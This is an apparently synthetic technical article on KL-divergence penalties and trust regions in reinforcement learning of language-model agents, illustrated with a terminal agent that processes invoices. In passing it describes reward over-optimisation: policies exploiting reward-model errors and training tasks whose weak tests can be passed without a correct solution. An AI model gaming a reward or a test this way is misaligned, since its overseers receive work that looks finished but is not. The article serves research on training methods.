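# Adaptive KL-divergence constraints on language model agents in multi-step tasks

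## Agents, reference models and KL divergence

An adaptive KL-divergence constraint limits how far reinforcement learning moves a language model's behaviour from that of an earlier version, and adjusts the limit's strength or target during training. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951, measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Researchers developed these constraints mostly on models that write one reply to one prompt. An agent may take dozens of actions before it receives a score, which makes the divergence harder to measure and the right limit harder to choose.

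### A terminal agent at work

A language model agent is a language model running in a loop with an environment. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that work through a command line. The model writes a command, and a surrounding program, called the harness, runs it and returns the output as text, which the model uses to write the next command.

Suppose the task is to read a folder of scanned invoices and write their totals into a file. The agent lists the folder and finds forty images. It writes a script to extract the text, but the script crashes because a library is missing. It installs the library, runs the script again, checks a few lines of the output, corrects a misread decimal point and declares the task finished. A test script compares the file with the correct totals only after this last step. The attempt scores 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise.

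Real tasks have a similar structure. Terminal-Bench, the standard benchmark for these agents, has 89 tasks. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes each one as a written instruction, an isolated software environment, a test suite and a reference solution. In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) generated 13,565 training tasks and allowed up to 64 tool calls on each. Attempts typically took 25 or 30 steps, and the reward came only at the end.

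A *policy* is the set of probabilities that a model assigns to its next token (a word or piece of a word) or its next action, given everything it has seen so far. A *turn* is one stretch of model output followed by a reply from a tool, a user or the environment. A *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt, including the model's tokens and the environment's replies. The *reward* is the number that training is meant to increase. In the invoice task, the crash message is part of the trajectory, but the policy did not produce it and only influenced whether such a message would appear.

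Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, formally distinguish training agents from the older practice of training chatbots on preferences. Preference training of a chatbot is a single-step decision problem, in which the episode ends after one response to one prompt. An agent faces many steps, in an environment that it observes only in part and that its actions change.

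The policy is also only one component of the agent. Ivison and colleagues ran the same 9-billion-parameter model in several harnesses before training it further. It solved 49.4% of the tasks in a lighter version of Terminal-Bench with their harness and 29.0% with OpenHands. A KL constraint acts on the policy and does not change the harness, tools or permissions.

### KL divergence and its two directions

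For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, the divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

where the sum runs over all outcomes x. In words, it is the average of the log-ratio between the two probabilities, with P deciding how much each outcome counts. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*. The result is zero when P and Q agree on everything, and positive otherwise.

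Take the moment in the invoice task when the script has run without errors. The agent can check the output or declare the task finished. Let the *reference model*, usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, check with probability 0.9 and finish with probability 0.1. After some training, the policy gives each option 0.5. Then

KL(policy‖reference) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats

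KL(reference‖policy) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats

KL divergence is not a true distance, partly because swapping the two distributions generally changes its value. Practitioners often call it "KL distance", a term that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes as colloquial.

From here on, *reverse KL* means KL(policy‖reference) and *forward KL* means KL(reference‖policy). *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) uses the same labels, but *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) calls KL(policy‖reference) the "direct" divergence and KL(reference‖policy) the "reverse" one. Because usage varies, the order of the two names inside the brackets is a safer guide than the label.

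The direction matters most when one model gives almost no probability to an action that the other sometimes takes. Suppose training drives the probability of finishing at once to zero, so that the policy always checks. The reverse KL is then only 0.11 nats, but the forward KL is infinite, because the reference model still finishes at once a tenth of the time. Now suppose instead that the policy has learned to delete the invoices with probability 0.1, while the reference model would do so once in a million times. The reverse KL is then 1.06 nats and the forward KL is 0.11. Reverse KL therefore penalises new behaviour heavily and lost behaviour lightly, and forward KL does the opposite.

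Researchers call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mode-covering" for this reason. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compares the two as penalties in training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and reports better results with reverse KL. The paper tentatively suggests that forward KL kept the outputs more random than is useful for mathematics. This result comes from one small model on one kind of problem, so it is not enough to decide which penalty is better for agents.

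Reverse KL is also practical to estimate because it averages over the policy's own samples, which reinforcement learning already produces. A training program can compute each sampled token's log-probability under both models and subtract the reference model's value from the policy's. Lambert's *Lecture 10* shows this in a few lines of code. In the invoice example, each "finish" contributes +1.61 and each "check" contributes −0.59. Each occurs half the time, so the average approaches 0.51 as the number of samples grows.

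### How reinforcement learning changes the policy

Reinforcement learning repeats a short cycle. The policy generates attempts, something scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its probabilities. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, reduces the adjustment to a product of two parts:

change in weights ∝ advantage × gradient of ln policy(action)

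The gradient is the direction in which to move the weights to make the action more likely. The *advantage* measures how much better the action turned out than average. Training raises the action's probability if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. The model becomes more likely to repeat what it did in attempts that went well, without being shown a correct solution.

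Algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage and how they keep updates from becoming too large. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from 2017, trains an additional model to predict the expected reward from each point in the text. The advantage is roughly the actual result minus this prediction. PPO also *clips* the update. For each token, it computes the ratio of the token's probability under the updated policy to its probability when the model generated it. The token stops contributing to the update if its advantage is positive and the ratio rises above a set range, or if its advantage is negative and the ratio falls below that range. For example, with a range of 0.8 to 1.2, a token with a positive advantage and an original probability of 0.30 stops contributing once its probability exceeds 0.36.

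Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), keeps PPO's clipping but drops the additional model, which is typically about as large as the policy. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline. If 8 of 32 attempts at the invoice task pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each token of a successful attempt then gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and each token of a failed one gets about −0.6.

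The scheme is crude for long tasks because it gives useful and pointless commands in the same successful trajectory equal credit. It also learns nothing from a group in which every attempt has the same reward. Ivison and colleagues used groups of 32 and found that every attempt failed on roughly 40% of the sampled tasks.

The score can come from a learned model or from a direct check. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. The policy then trains against this learned score and, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, may exploit the reward model's errors. RLHF therefore usually subtracts a penalty for reverse KL from the reward. A *verifiable reward* comes from checking the result directly. In the version described in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of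 Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), an answer earns 1 if it is equivalent to the known solution and 0 otherwise. For terminal agents, unit tests provide the check.

A verifiable reward can also be wrong, because the check that produces it may not measure the right thing. Ivison and colleagues had a stronger language model review their first 14,601 generated tasks. It flagged 76.4% for tests too weak to enforce a correct solution and another 10.9% for leaving the answer or the tests in the starting environment. They repaired most of these tasks and dropped the rest. The 9-billion-parameter model scored 65.6% on the lighter benchmark after training on the resulting set, compared with 59.8% after training on the unrepaired tasks.

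### Two limits that are easy to confuse

Training involves up to three versions of the model. The policy is the version being trained, and its weights keep changing. The reference model stays fixed for a long time or permanently. The *sampling policy*, which generated the current batch of trajectories, is a recent copy of the policy, often only a few updates old.

A *trust region* is a limit on how far the new policy may diverge from the sampling policy. The limit is needed because the trajectories are evidence about the policy that produced them, and they become less useful as updates move further from that policy. Trust region policy optimisation, PPO's predecessor, imposes the limit explicitly by requiring the average KL(sampling policy‖new policy) to stay below a threshold δ (*Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, 2026). *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the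 method's theoretical guarantee also holds with the two policies in the reverse order. PPO replaces this constraint with clipping, which requires less computation but puts no hard bound on the KL divergence or on the drift that builds up over many updates (Rane, Tyagi and Manry, *OR Else*, 2026).

A penalty on divergence from the reference model addresses that accumulated drift. In the invoice example, the reference model finished at once with probability 0.1. Suppose each update raises that probability by a factor of 1.2, the edge of the clipping band. After nine updates it has passed 0.5, and the policy is about half a nat from the reference model, although no single update was large. A policy can also stay near its starting point overall and still make one update too large for the data it is based on.

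*DeepSeekMath* combines both limits in one formula. The clipped ratio compares the policy with the sampling policy, and a separate penalty equals β times the estimated reverse KL between the policy and the reference model. The *KL coefficient* β is set to 0.04. The algorithm refreshes the sampling policy before every batch and the reference model only at the start of each much longer round. In the training run, the model received a single update per batch. The policy and the sampling policy were therefore identical at each update, so clipping had no effect and only the reference term constrained the policy.

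In *TMAX*, Ivison and colleagues trained terminal agents with β set to zero, so training did not penalize divergence from the starting model. They did limit divergence from the sampling policy, using a method from *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The method leaves a token out of the update when its probabilities under the sampling policy and the policy being trained differ too much. They set the threshold at 0.1 on an approximation to total variation, which, unlike KL, uses the difference between probabilities rather than their ratio. Their system generated trajectories and updated weights at the same time, so the sampling policy could be up to four steps behind the policy being trained.

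According to Lambert, several other agent recipes from 2026 have also dropped the reference penalty and focused on drift from the sampling policy. But the RLHF Book still lists the penalty against a reference policy as the most common form of control in RLHF. The description "trained with a KL constraint" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model the agent's divergence was measured from.

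The term "reference policy" has more than one meaning. In *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025), it may mean the sampling policy, the fine-tuned model at the start of training or some other prior. *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* (2025) uses the pre-trained model as the reference in its KL term, but a few lines later also calls the sampling policy the "reference policy".

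Both limits apply during training. Developers normally deploy the trained model without the reference model or the sampling policy, so nothing computes a divergence while the agent carries out a task such as processing invoices. A few methods do limit divergence in a running agent, but most KL constraints affect how likely the agent is to take an action and cannot block a particular command. An agent with a low average divergence in training can still take a rare, harmful action, because an action with a very small probability adds very little to the average.

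## The fixed KL penalty and the reasons for it

In its simplest form, the penalty on divergence from the reference model has a single coefficient, β, which stays the same throughout training. Training then tries to maximise

J(policy) = average reward − β · KL(policy‖reference)

with both terms averaged over the policy's own samples. The coefficient is a price. At β = 0.1, a change in behaviour that adds one nat of divergence has to raise the average reward by more than 0.1 to be worthwhile.

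### The policy that maximises the objective

For any reference model, reward and β above zero, a formula gives the best possible policy:

optimum(x) = reference(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Here x is a complete output and r(x) is its reward. Z is the sum of reference(x) · exp(r(x)/β) over all outputs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Lambert calls the resulting distribution the "reward-tilted reference".

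Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging it gives r(x) = β · [ln optimum(x) − ln reference(x) + ln Z]. If this expression replaces the reward in J, the reference terms cancel and leave

J(policy) = β · ln Z − β · KL(policy‖optimum)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is zero only when the policy equals the optimum, so J is highest there. If a neural network cannot represent the optimum exactly, the best policy it can represent is the one with the smallest reverse KL from the optimum.

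Suppose the invoice agent has three ways to end its task. It can finish at once, which never passes the tests; check a few lines, which passes half the time; or check every total, which always passes. The reference model chooses these with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. At β = 1, the formula multiplies them by 1, e^0.5 and e, giving 0.70, 0.41 and 0.14. These add up to 1.25, and dividing each by that sum gives the optimal probabilities.

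| | Finish at once | Check a few lines | Check every total | Average reward | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | | |
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Optimum at β = 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.59 |

The formula multiplies the odds between any two outputs by exp(difference in reward/β). The reference model is 14 times as likely to finish at once as to check every total. At β = 1, the optimum is still about 5 times as likely to finish at once. At β = 0.2, the multiplier is e^5, or 148, and a full check becomes about 11 times as likely as finishing at once. The optimum still does not always choose the best action, because a policy that always checked every total would get a reward of 1 but diverge from the reference model by 3.0 nats, for a J of 0.40, compared with 0.48 for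 the optimum.

When the reward of each output is either 0 or 1, the formula multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β). A reference model that passes 25% of the time becomes a policy that passes 48% of the time at β = 1 and 98% at β = 0.2. Dymetman therefore suggests choosing a target success rate and calculating β from it. A target of 90% here requires a β of about 0.30. These figures do not carry over directly to GRPO, which rescales rewards within each group of attempts.

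### A price or a budget

Developers can also set a *KL budget*, which limits the divergence itself. They then try to maximise the average reward while keeping KL(policy‖reference) at or below some number K.

A Lagrange multiplier, β, connects the two formulations by replacing the limit on KL with a penalty. We subtract β · (KL − K) from the average reward and find the β at which the best policy uses exactly K nats. For any given β, β · K is constant, so the policy that maximises this expression also maximises J. In the example, budgets of 0.05, 0.5 and 1.59 nats correspond to β values of 1, about 0.37 and 0.2. β is also the rate at which the best achievable reward rises with the budget, so at 0.5 nats, another 0.01 nats would add about 0.0037 to the reward. Above 3.0 nats, β is zero because the policy can already check every total every time and the budget no longer restricts it.

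The equivalence between a penalty and a budget holds only for a fixed reward function. If a developer doubles all the rewards and leaves β at 1, the divergence of the optimum rises from 0.05 to 0.25 nats. With a budget of 0.05 nats, the optimum would stay the same. Real training also stops short of the optimum, so the same β can lead to different divergences. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues saw this in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), in runs that differed only in their random seeds. In some of their experiments, a feedback controller adjusted β to reach a chosen divergence.

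### From melodies to human feedback

The KL penalty came into sequence modelling through work on music generation. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) started with a recurrent neural network, an older kind of sequence model, that had learned from data to predict the next note of a melody. Its tunes wandered and repeated notes too often. The researchers rewarded it for following rules of music theory, but those rules don't fully describe good music, and training on them alone could erase what the network had learned from real melodies. So they kept a frozen copy of the network and maximised average reward/c − KL(policy‖frozen copy), where the constant c plays the same role as β.

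They also tried adding the frozen copy's log-probability to the reward. The best policy under that rule is deterministic. In the invoice example, it would always finish at once when β = 1 and always check every total when β = 0.2. The KL penalty adds one more term, which rewards the policy's entropy, or randomness, and so keeps the best policy spread over several outputs.

The mathematics came from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent is penalized for departing from a default policy. Ψ-learning, an earlier method in that field, used the previous iteration's policy as the default, which makes it closer to a trust region. Jaques and colleagues instead used a model trained on data as the default, and showed that the method also worked for generating drug-like molecules.

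Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied the penalty to RLHF. They asked people to choose the best of four texts and trained a reward model on the choices. They then trained the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to maximize the reward minus the reverse KL penalty. After training on 5,000 human comparisons, the model produced continuations that people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time.

They gave three reasons for the penalty. It preserves randomness, and it keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. In their style tasks it also helped define success, because people judged only the style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. When they replaced human judgement with a classifier that scored how positive a text was, allowing more divergence raised the score but made the writing less natural.

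### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that the penalty changes the problem that training solves. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the outputs with the highest reward. They call this distribution collapse, and cite cases from translation, dialogue and code generation in which models became repetitive or less fluent. Better rewards and better exploration would not remove the problem, because even if a reward function captured human preferences perfectly, the policy that maximised it might write the same excellent sentence every time.

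With the penalty, the optimum has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference model is the *prior*, the probabilities before considering the reward. The factor exp(r/β) serves as the evidence, and the tilted distribution is the *posterior*, the prior updated by the evidence. A large β makes the evidence weak, so the update is small.

This view usefully separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. Reinforcement learning approaches the target by changing the model's weights, but a developer can instead filter the reference model's outputs as it runs, discarding unacceptable ones and sampling again. Korbak and colleagues credit the penalty, rather than reward maximisation, for the success of RLHF. Their evidence is that reward maximisation alone leads to collapse, whereas generative distributional control, a non-RL method that minimises forward KL to a target, gets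 comparable results.

The equivalence is exact, but it does not justify a particular penalty. Using exp(r/β) to turn a reward into evidence is still a choice, and Bayes' rule does not determine β. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view offers little help in choosing such settings and does not yet explain why reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence in experiments by Bai and colleagues (2022).

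*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole trajectories, so the result is not limited to single replies. When the environment is unpredictable, however, tilting the distribution of trajectories towards high reward would also make lucky responses from the environment more common. The policy cannot control those responses, so it can only get as close to the tilted distribution as the environment allows.

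Dymetman analyses another difficulty with rewards of 0 and 1. Every policy that always succeeds has the same average reward, whether it produces one solution or a thousand. Among these policies, the penalty favours the one closest to the reference model in reverse KL. As β approaches zero, the optimum therefore approaches the reference model restricted to its successful outputs, with their relative probabilities unchanged.

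A network that cannot represent this distribution may learn a quite different one. Dymetman's toy example has five outputs, three of them correct. One candidate policy is correct 93% of the time and spreads its correct answers almost exactly as the ideal policy would. Another is correct 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. The first has the higher J when β is large, but the second does when β is below about 0.06, because the small gain in correctness then outweighs the penalty for concentrating on one answer. A weak penalty therefore gives less protection against collapse than the formula for the ideal optimum implies.

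### Over-optimisation of a learned reward

Ziegler and colleagues wanted to keep the policy in the region where the reward model could still be trusted. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as the policy leaves that region. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they used PPO to train GPT-3-type policies, mostly with 1.2 billion parameters, to score well on a proxy, and tracked the gold score as well.

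The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score went on improving. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with the curve

R(d) = d · (a − b · ln d)

where d is the square root of the reverse KL from the initial policy, and a and b are constants estimated from the data. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Larger proxies had a smaller b, which puts the peak further from the initial policy. *Best-of-n sampling*, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, produced a rise and fall too, but used much less divergence for a given improvement. The amount of divergence at which a policy becomes over-optimised therefore depends on the method that produced it.

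These results support limiting divergence, but the explicit penalty did no better than stopping training early. Gao and colleagues set β to zero in most of their reinforcement learning runs and varied it in one group. In that group, the gold score at a given divergence did not depend on β. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence, so it widened the gap between the two. This fits the formula for the optimum, which gives the highest proxy reward for the divergence it uses and does not include the reward that people actually want. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) concludes that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping at a KL threshold.

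Gao and colleagues cautioned that their finding about the penalty might be particularly sensitive to training settings. Even without the penalty, PPO limited each update in their runs, which slowed the drift from the initial policy. For work on agents, the experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because they used single replies and GPT-3 models. The researchers considered these models too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and warned that the curves might not hold for more capable systems.

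The rise and fall also occurs without PPO or a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It used GPT-4's judgements to measure quality, and the same curve fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve.

### Forgetting

Another reason to stay close to the reference model is to protect abilities that the new training does not exercise. An agent that learns to process invoices should still be able to write a program or follow an unrelated instruction. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested how closely the loss of such abilities tracks divergence from the reference model.

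They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small language model, separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. For each task they compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. GRPO used only a reward for success, with no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models under different settings and measured forgetting on unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, instruction following and programming. At similar performance on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept much more of their earlier ability. A 7-billion-parameter robot-control model showed the same pattern.

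To find out why, the researchers built a much smaller experiment. They first trained a three-layer network to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. They then trained it only to say whether a digit was even or odd, accepting any even digit as the answer for an even one, so many different policies could be perfectly accurate. Divergence from the original network on the digits predicted how much the network forgot about clothing, with an R² of 0.96 (an R² of 1 would be a perfect fit). Measures of how far the weights had moved reached an R² of at most 0.58. In the language models, divergence on the new task predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.71.

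An experiment supports the view that divergence matters more than the training method. The researchers found the perfectly accurate labelling of the digits that stayed closest to the original network, and used it for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting network forgot even less than the ones trained by reinforcement learning. In the chemistry task, they also compared methods that did and did not learn from wrong answers, and found that the important difference was whether a method trained on the model's own samples. Such samples are already reasonably likely under the current policy, so training on them tends to shift probability between existing behaviours.

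The R² of 0.96 is for forward KL, which is more sensitive to lost behaviour, whereas the usual penalty limits reverse KL. Reverse KL predicted forgetting almost as well in the digit experiment, with an R² of 0.93, so penalizing it could plausibly help, but Shenfeld and colleagues did not test this. Their results show that low divergence accompanies low forgetting, and that reinforcement learning can achieve both with β set to zero.

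Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with 0/1 rewards and no penalty converges to the always-successful policy closest to its starting point in reverse KL. This is consistent with Dymetman's point that the objective alone does not determine which successful policy training reaches, because their proof also accounts for the path that training takes. The theorem assumes a convex family of policies, meaning that a mixture of any two policies in the family is also in it. Neural networks generally do not satisfy this condition, so it does not guarantee that a real model will keep its variety of solutions. The experiments also leave out methods, common in agent training, that train on samples from an older version of the policy.

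### Why training on verifiable rewards often drops the penalty

The case for a KL penalty is weaker when a program checks the answer. A learned reward model can become unreliable on text unlike its training data, but a program checks a mathematical answer the same way however unusual the reasoning behind it. Lambert says the penalty now plays a smaller role because this lowers the risk of over-optimisation. The argument holds only if the check is sound.

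A penalty may also hold back useful changes. Learning to reason at length can require a model to write in ways that its reference model rarely does, and the penalty applies to all of that divergence, whether or not it causes harm. Dymetman describes recent work that rejects the penalty as too conservative for long reasoning. Omitting it has become routine. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, states the standard objective with the penalty but sets β to zero for its main experiments, citing recent practice. Without the penalty, developers also don't need to run the reference model on every training sample, unless they want to monitor the divergence. Lambert shows a 7-billion-parameter model trained on verifiable rewards without the penalty. Over about a million attempts, its reward climbed, while its divergence from the reference model rose and then fluctuated with no sign of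 breakdown.

In *AGPO*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared several small values of β. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems with a variant of GRPO, keeping the method's other main setting fixed. The table gives the percentage of problems the model solved with a single attempt.

| Benchmark | β = 0 | β = 0.0005 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 77.2 | 76.8 | 76.3 |
| Olympiad | 38.6 | 38.0 | 37.4 |
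| AIME 2024 | 30.1 | 29.2 | 28.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 11.2 | 10.3 | 10.0 |
| GaoKao 2024 | 61.5 | 60.8 | 60.1 |

Accuracy fell on all five benchmarks as the penalty increased. It was 0.9 to 1.6 percentage points lower with the largest penalty than with none. Xu and colleagues report no error bars, but the consistent order makes chance a less likely explanation. Removing the penalty also did not reduce the range of problems the model could solve. With 256 attempts per problem, the scores for the three settings differed by less than a point on every benchmark, and having no penalty (β = 0) was best or tied for best on each.

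The result applies most directly to Xu and colleagues' own algorithm, which learns mainly by making wrong answers less likely. This spreads probability over the remaining answers and helps keep the outputs varied without a penalty. Xu and colleagues say that ordinary GRPO and PPO depend more on the KL constraint, and they kept a penalty in both for their comparisons, with β at 0.005 and 0.001. They also found that performance declined noticeably when training with β = 0 continued for hundreds of updates. The best β for a short run may therefore be too low for a long one.

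## Measuring divergence over a multi-step task

The effect of a KL coefficient depends on whether it multiplies the divergence for a single token, a turn or a whole trajectory. Over a long task, these values can differ by a factor of thousands. The training program also has to estimate the divergence from samples, and some common methods push the policy in a direction its developers did not intend.

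### From tokens to trajectories

A trajectory alternates between the model's tokens and the environment's replies, so its probability is a product of two sets of factors:

P(trajectory) = ∏ policy(token | everything before it) × ∏ environment(reply | everything before it)

Under the reference model, the first set of factors changes and the second does not, because the computer runs a command in the same way whichever model wrote it. The environment's factors therefore cancel in the ratio of the two probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum over the model's own tokens:

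ln [ P(trajectory under policy) / P(trajectory under reference) ] = Σ ln [ policy(token) / reference(token) ]

Averaging both sides over trajectories that the policy generates gives

KL(trajectory) = average of Σ KL(token)

where KL(token) is the reverse KL between the two models' next-token probabilities, given everything before that point. This is the chain rule for KL divergence, and it is exact. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TeamTR*, a method for training teams of language models that take turns writing in a shared context, prove it for a single message of variable length. The cancellation extends it to tasks with many turns.

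The environment still affects the total, because it helps determine which situations the policy encounters. If the invoice agent's script crashes, the total includes the tokens the policy writes to repair it.

The sum must exclude the crash message. When a program scores a transcript, the language model assigns a probability to every token, including tokens from tools, but the probabilities of tool tokens are predictions about the environment, not actions by the agent. The program therefore applies a *mask*, a list of ones and zeros that marks the tokens the model wrote. Suppose training has made the policy better at predicting the crash message, so that it gives the message a probability of 0.5 while the reference model gives it 0.1. Without a mask, the message would add 1.61 nats to the measured divergence, although the agent behaves exactly as before. Tool output can run to thousands of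 tokens, so this error can easily exceed the real divergence. Xie and colleagues follow the same rule within their teams, where each member's divergence includes only the tokens that member wrote.

### Averages, sums and length

Suppose the policy writes 200 tokens per turn and diverges from the reference model by 0.002 nats per token on average. Over 30 turns, the trajectory's divergence is 30 × 200 × 0.002 = 12 nats. Over 5 turns it is 2 nats.

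| | 5 turns | 30 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens written by the model | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Average divergence per token (nats) | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Divergence of the trajectory (nats) | 2 | 12 |
| Typical ratio of the trajectory's probabilities under the two models | 7 | 163,000 |
| Penalty on the sum at β = 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.48 |

The formula for the optimal policy uses the sum because it applies to complete outputs. In this example, the summed penalty cancels nearly half the reward for a successful 30-turn attempt. If two strategies succeed equally often and diverge equally per token, the shorter one earns more reward after the penalty. The policy may also skip a useful check because the extra turn adds divergence. This pressure towards short attempts is part of the objective, and it means developers cannot reuse a β or KL budget from short tasks on long ones without adjusting it. A budget of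 2 nats allows 0.002 nats per token over 5 turns and 0.00033 over 30.

Averaging over tokens removes this pressure but favors longer attempts. If the program subtracts β times the average from the reward, each nat of divergence reduces the reward by β divided by the number of tokens, so the penalty per nat shrinks as the attempt gets longer. The policy can also lower the average by adding text that the reference model would have written too. Adding 6,000 such tokens to the 30-turn attempt lowers its average to 0.001 nats, while the sum remains 12.

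The result is different again when the program divides both the advantage term and the KL term by length. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an open-weight model from DeepSeek, averages both terms in GRPO over the tokens of each response. This keeps the balance between reward and penalty the same at every length, but each token of a 6,000-token response has a sixth of the influence of a token in a 1,000-token response. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of KL penalties, instead divides by the number of tokens in the whole batch, which gives every token the same weight.

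Response length also affects trust regions. *DeepSeek-V3.2* excludes a response with a negative advantage from the update if the log-ratio between the sampling policy and the current policy, averaged over its tokens, exceeds a threshold. A response six times as long as another can therefore have six times the total log-ratio before the rule excludes it.

An average does limit the sum if there is a maximum length. Xie and colleagues prove that if the expected per-token average is at most δ̄ and no message has more than T_max tokens, then

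KL(message) ≤ T_max · δ̄

The proof is written for the divergence from a policy before an update to the same policy after it, but it holds for any two models as long as the samples come from the first. It also holds for a trajectory, where T_max is the most tokens the model may write in one attempt. An average of 0.002 nats per token and a maximum of 6,000 tokens therefore guarantee a divergence of at most 12 nats over the trajectory.

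Replacing the maximum length with the average length would tighten the limit but make it invalid, because long attempts may diverge more per token. Suppose nine attempts out of ten have 1,000 tokens and diverge by 0.001 nats per token, and the tenth has 6,000 tokens and diverges by 0.011 nats per token. Multiplying the per-token average across attempts (0.002) by the average length (1,500) gives 3 nats. The true average is 7.5 nats per attempt, because the long attempt diverges by 66 nats in total.

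The guarantee is weak when outputs can be long. Xie and colleagues allowed outputs of up to 32,768 tokens and limited each update to 0.01 nats per message. To guarantee that limit through the per-token average, they would have had to keep the average below about 0.0000003 nats. Instead, they added up the log-ratios within each message and averaged the totals over messages.

### States that the reference model might never reach

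Reverse KL averages over the policy's own samples, so the program runs the reference model on transcripts that the reference model might never have produced.

Suppose the invoice agent has learned to always begin by installing a different text-extraction tool, which the reference model would do once in 10,000 attempts. This choice adds ln(10,000), or 9.2 nats, to the divergence. From then on, the transcript shows the tool already in place, and the reference model may assign high probability to the same commands as the policy. The remaining 29 turns could then add almost nothing. A complete change of strategy can therefore appear as a short spike followed by a long stretch of near-zero divergence. The low values show only that the two models would continue in similar ways from those points, which the reference model would rarely have reached by itself.

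The reference model's probabilities may also be unreliable in such places, because the model has to extrapolate to histories unlike those it produces. A penalty there pulls the policy towards these probabilities whether or not they make sense. Reverse KL excludes situations that the policy no longer reaches. For example, if the policy has stopped opening an error log, reverse KL includes the change in that decision, but not what the reference model would have done after reading the log.

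When a team's members learn one after another, each member's update changes the text that the others receive. Xie and colleagues trained a team of three 8-billion-parameter models this way. The team solved 88.1% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition when it generated new transcripts before each member's update, and 71.1% when it reused transcripts from before the first update. Old transcripts distort the reward signal as well as the divergence, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from mismeasured divergence.

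Measuring divergence token by token also counts differences in wording that do not change what the agent does. Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, avoid this by grouping responses by the task state they lead to and comparing how often the trained and reference agents make each transition. This grouping can lower the KL divergence but never raise it.

### The estimators k1, k2 and k3

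Calculating KL(token) exactly requires both models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000, at every position. Most training programs use only the token that the policy actually wrote, although EMA-PG's top-k estimator offers a compromise between the two. Let r be the ratio reference(token)/policy(token). Three estimators, which the researcher John Schulman described in 2020, are in common use:

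k1 = −ln r

k2 = ½ · (ln r)²

k3 = r − 1 − ln r

In the earlier invoice example, the agent chooses between checking its output and finishing at once. The probability of checking is 0.5 under the policy and 0.9 under the reference model, so the true reverse KL is 0.51 nats.

| Sampled action | r | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish at once | 0.2 | 1.61 | 1.30 | 0.81 |
| Check the output | 1.8 | −0.59 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
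| Average | 1 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

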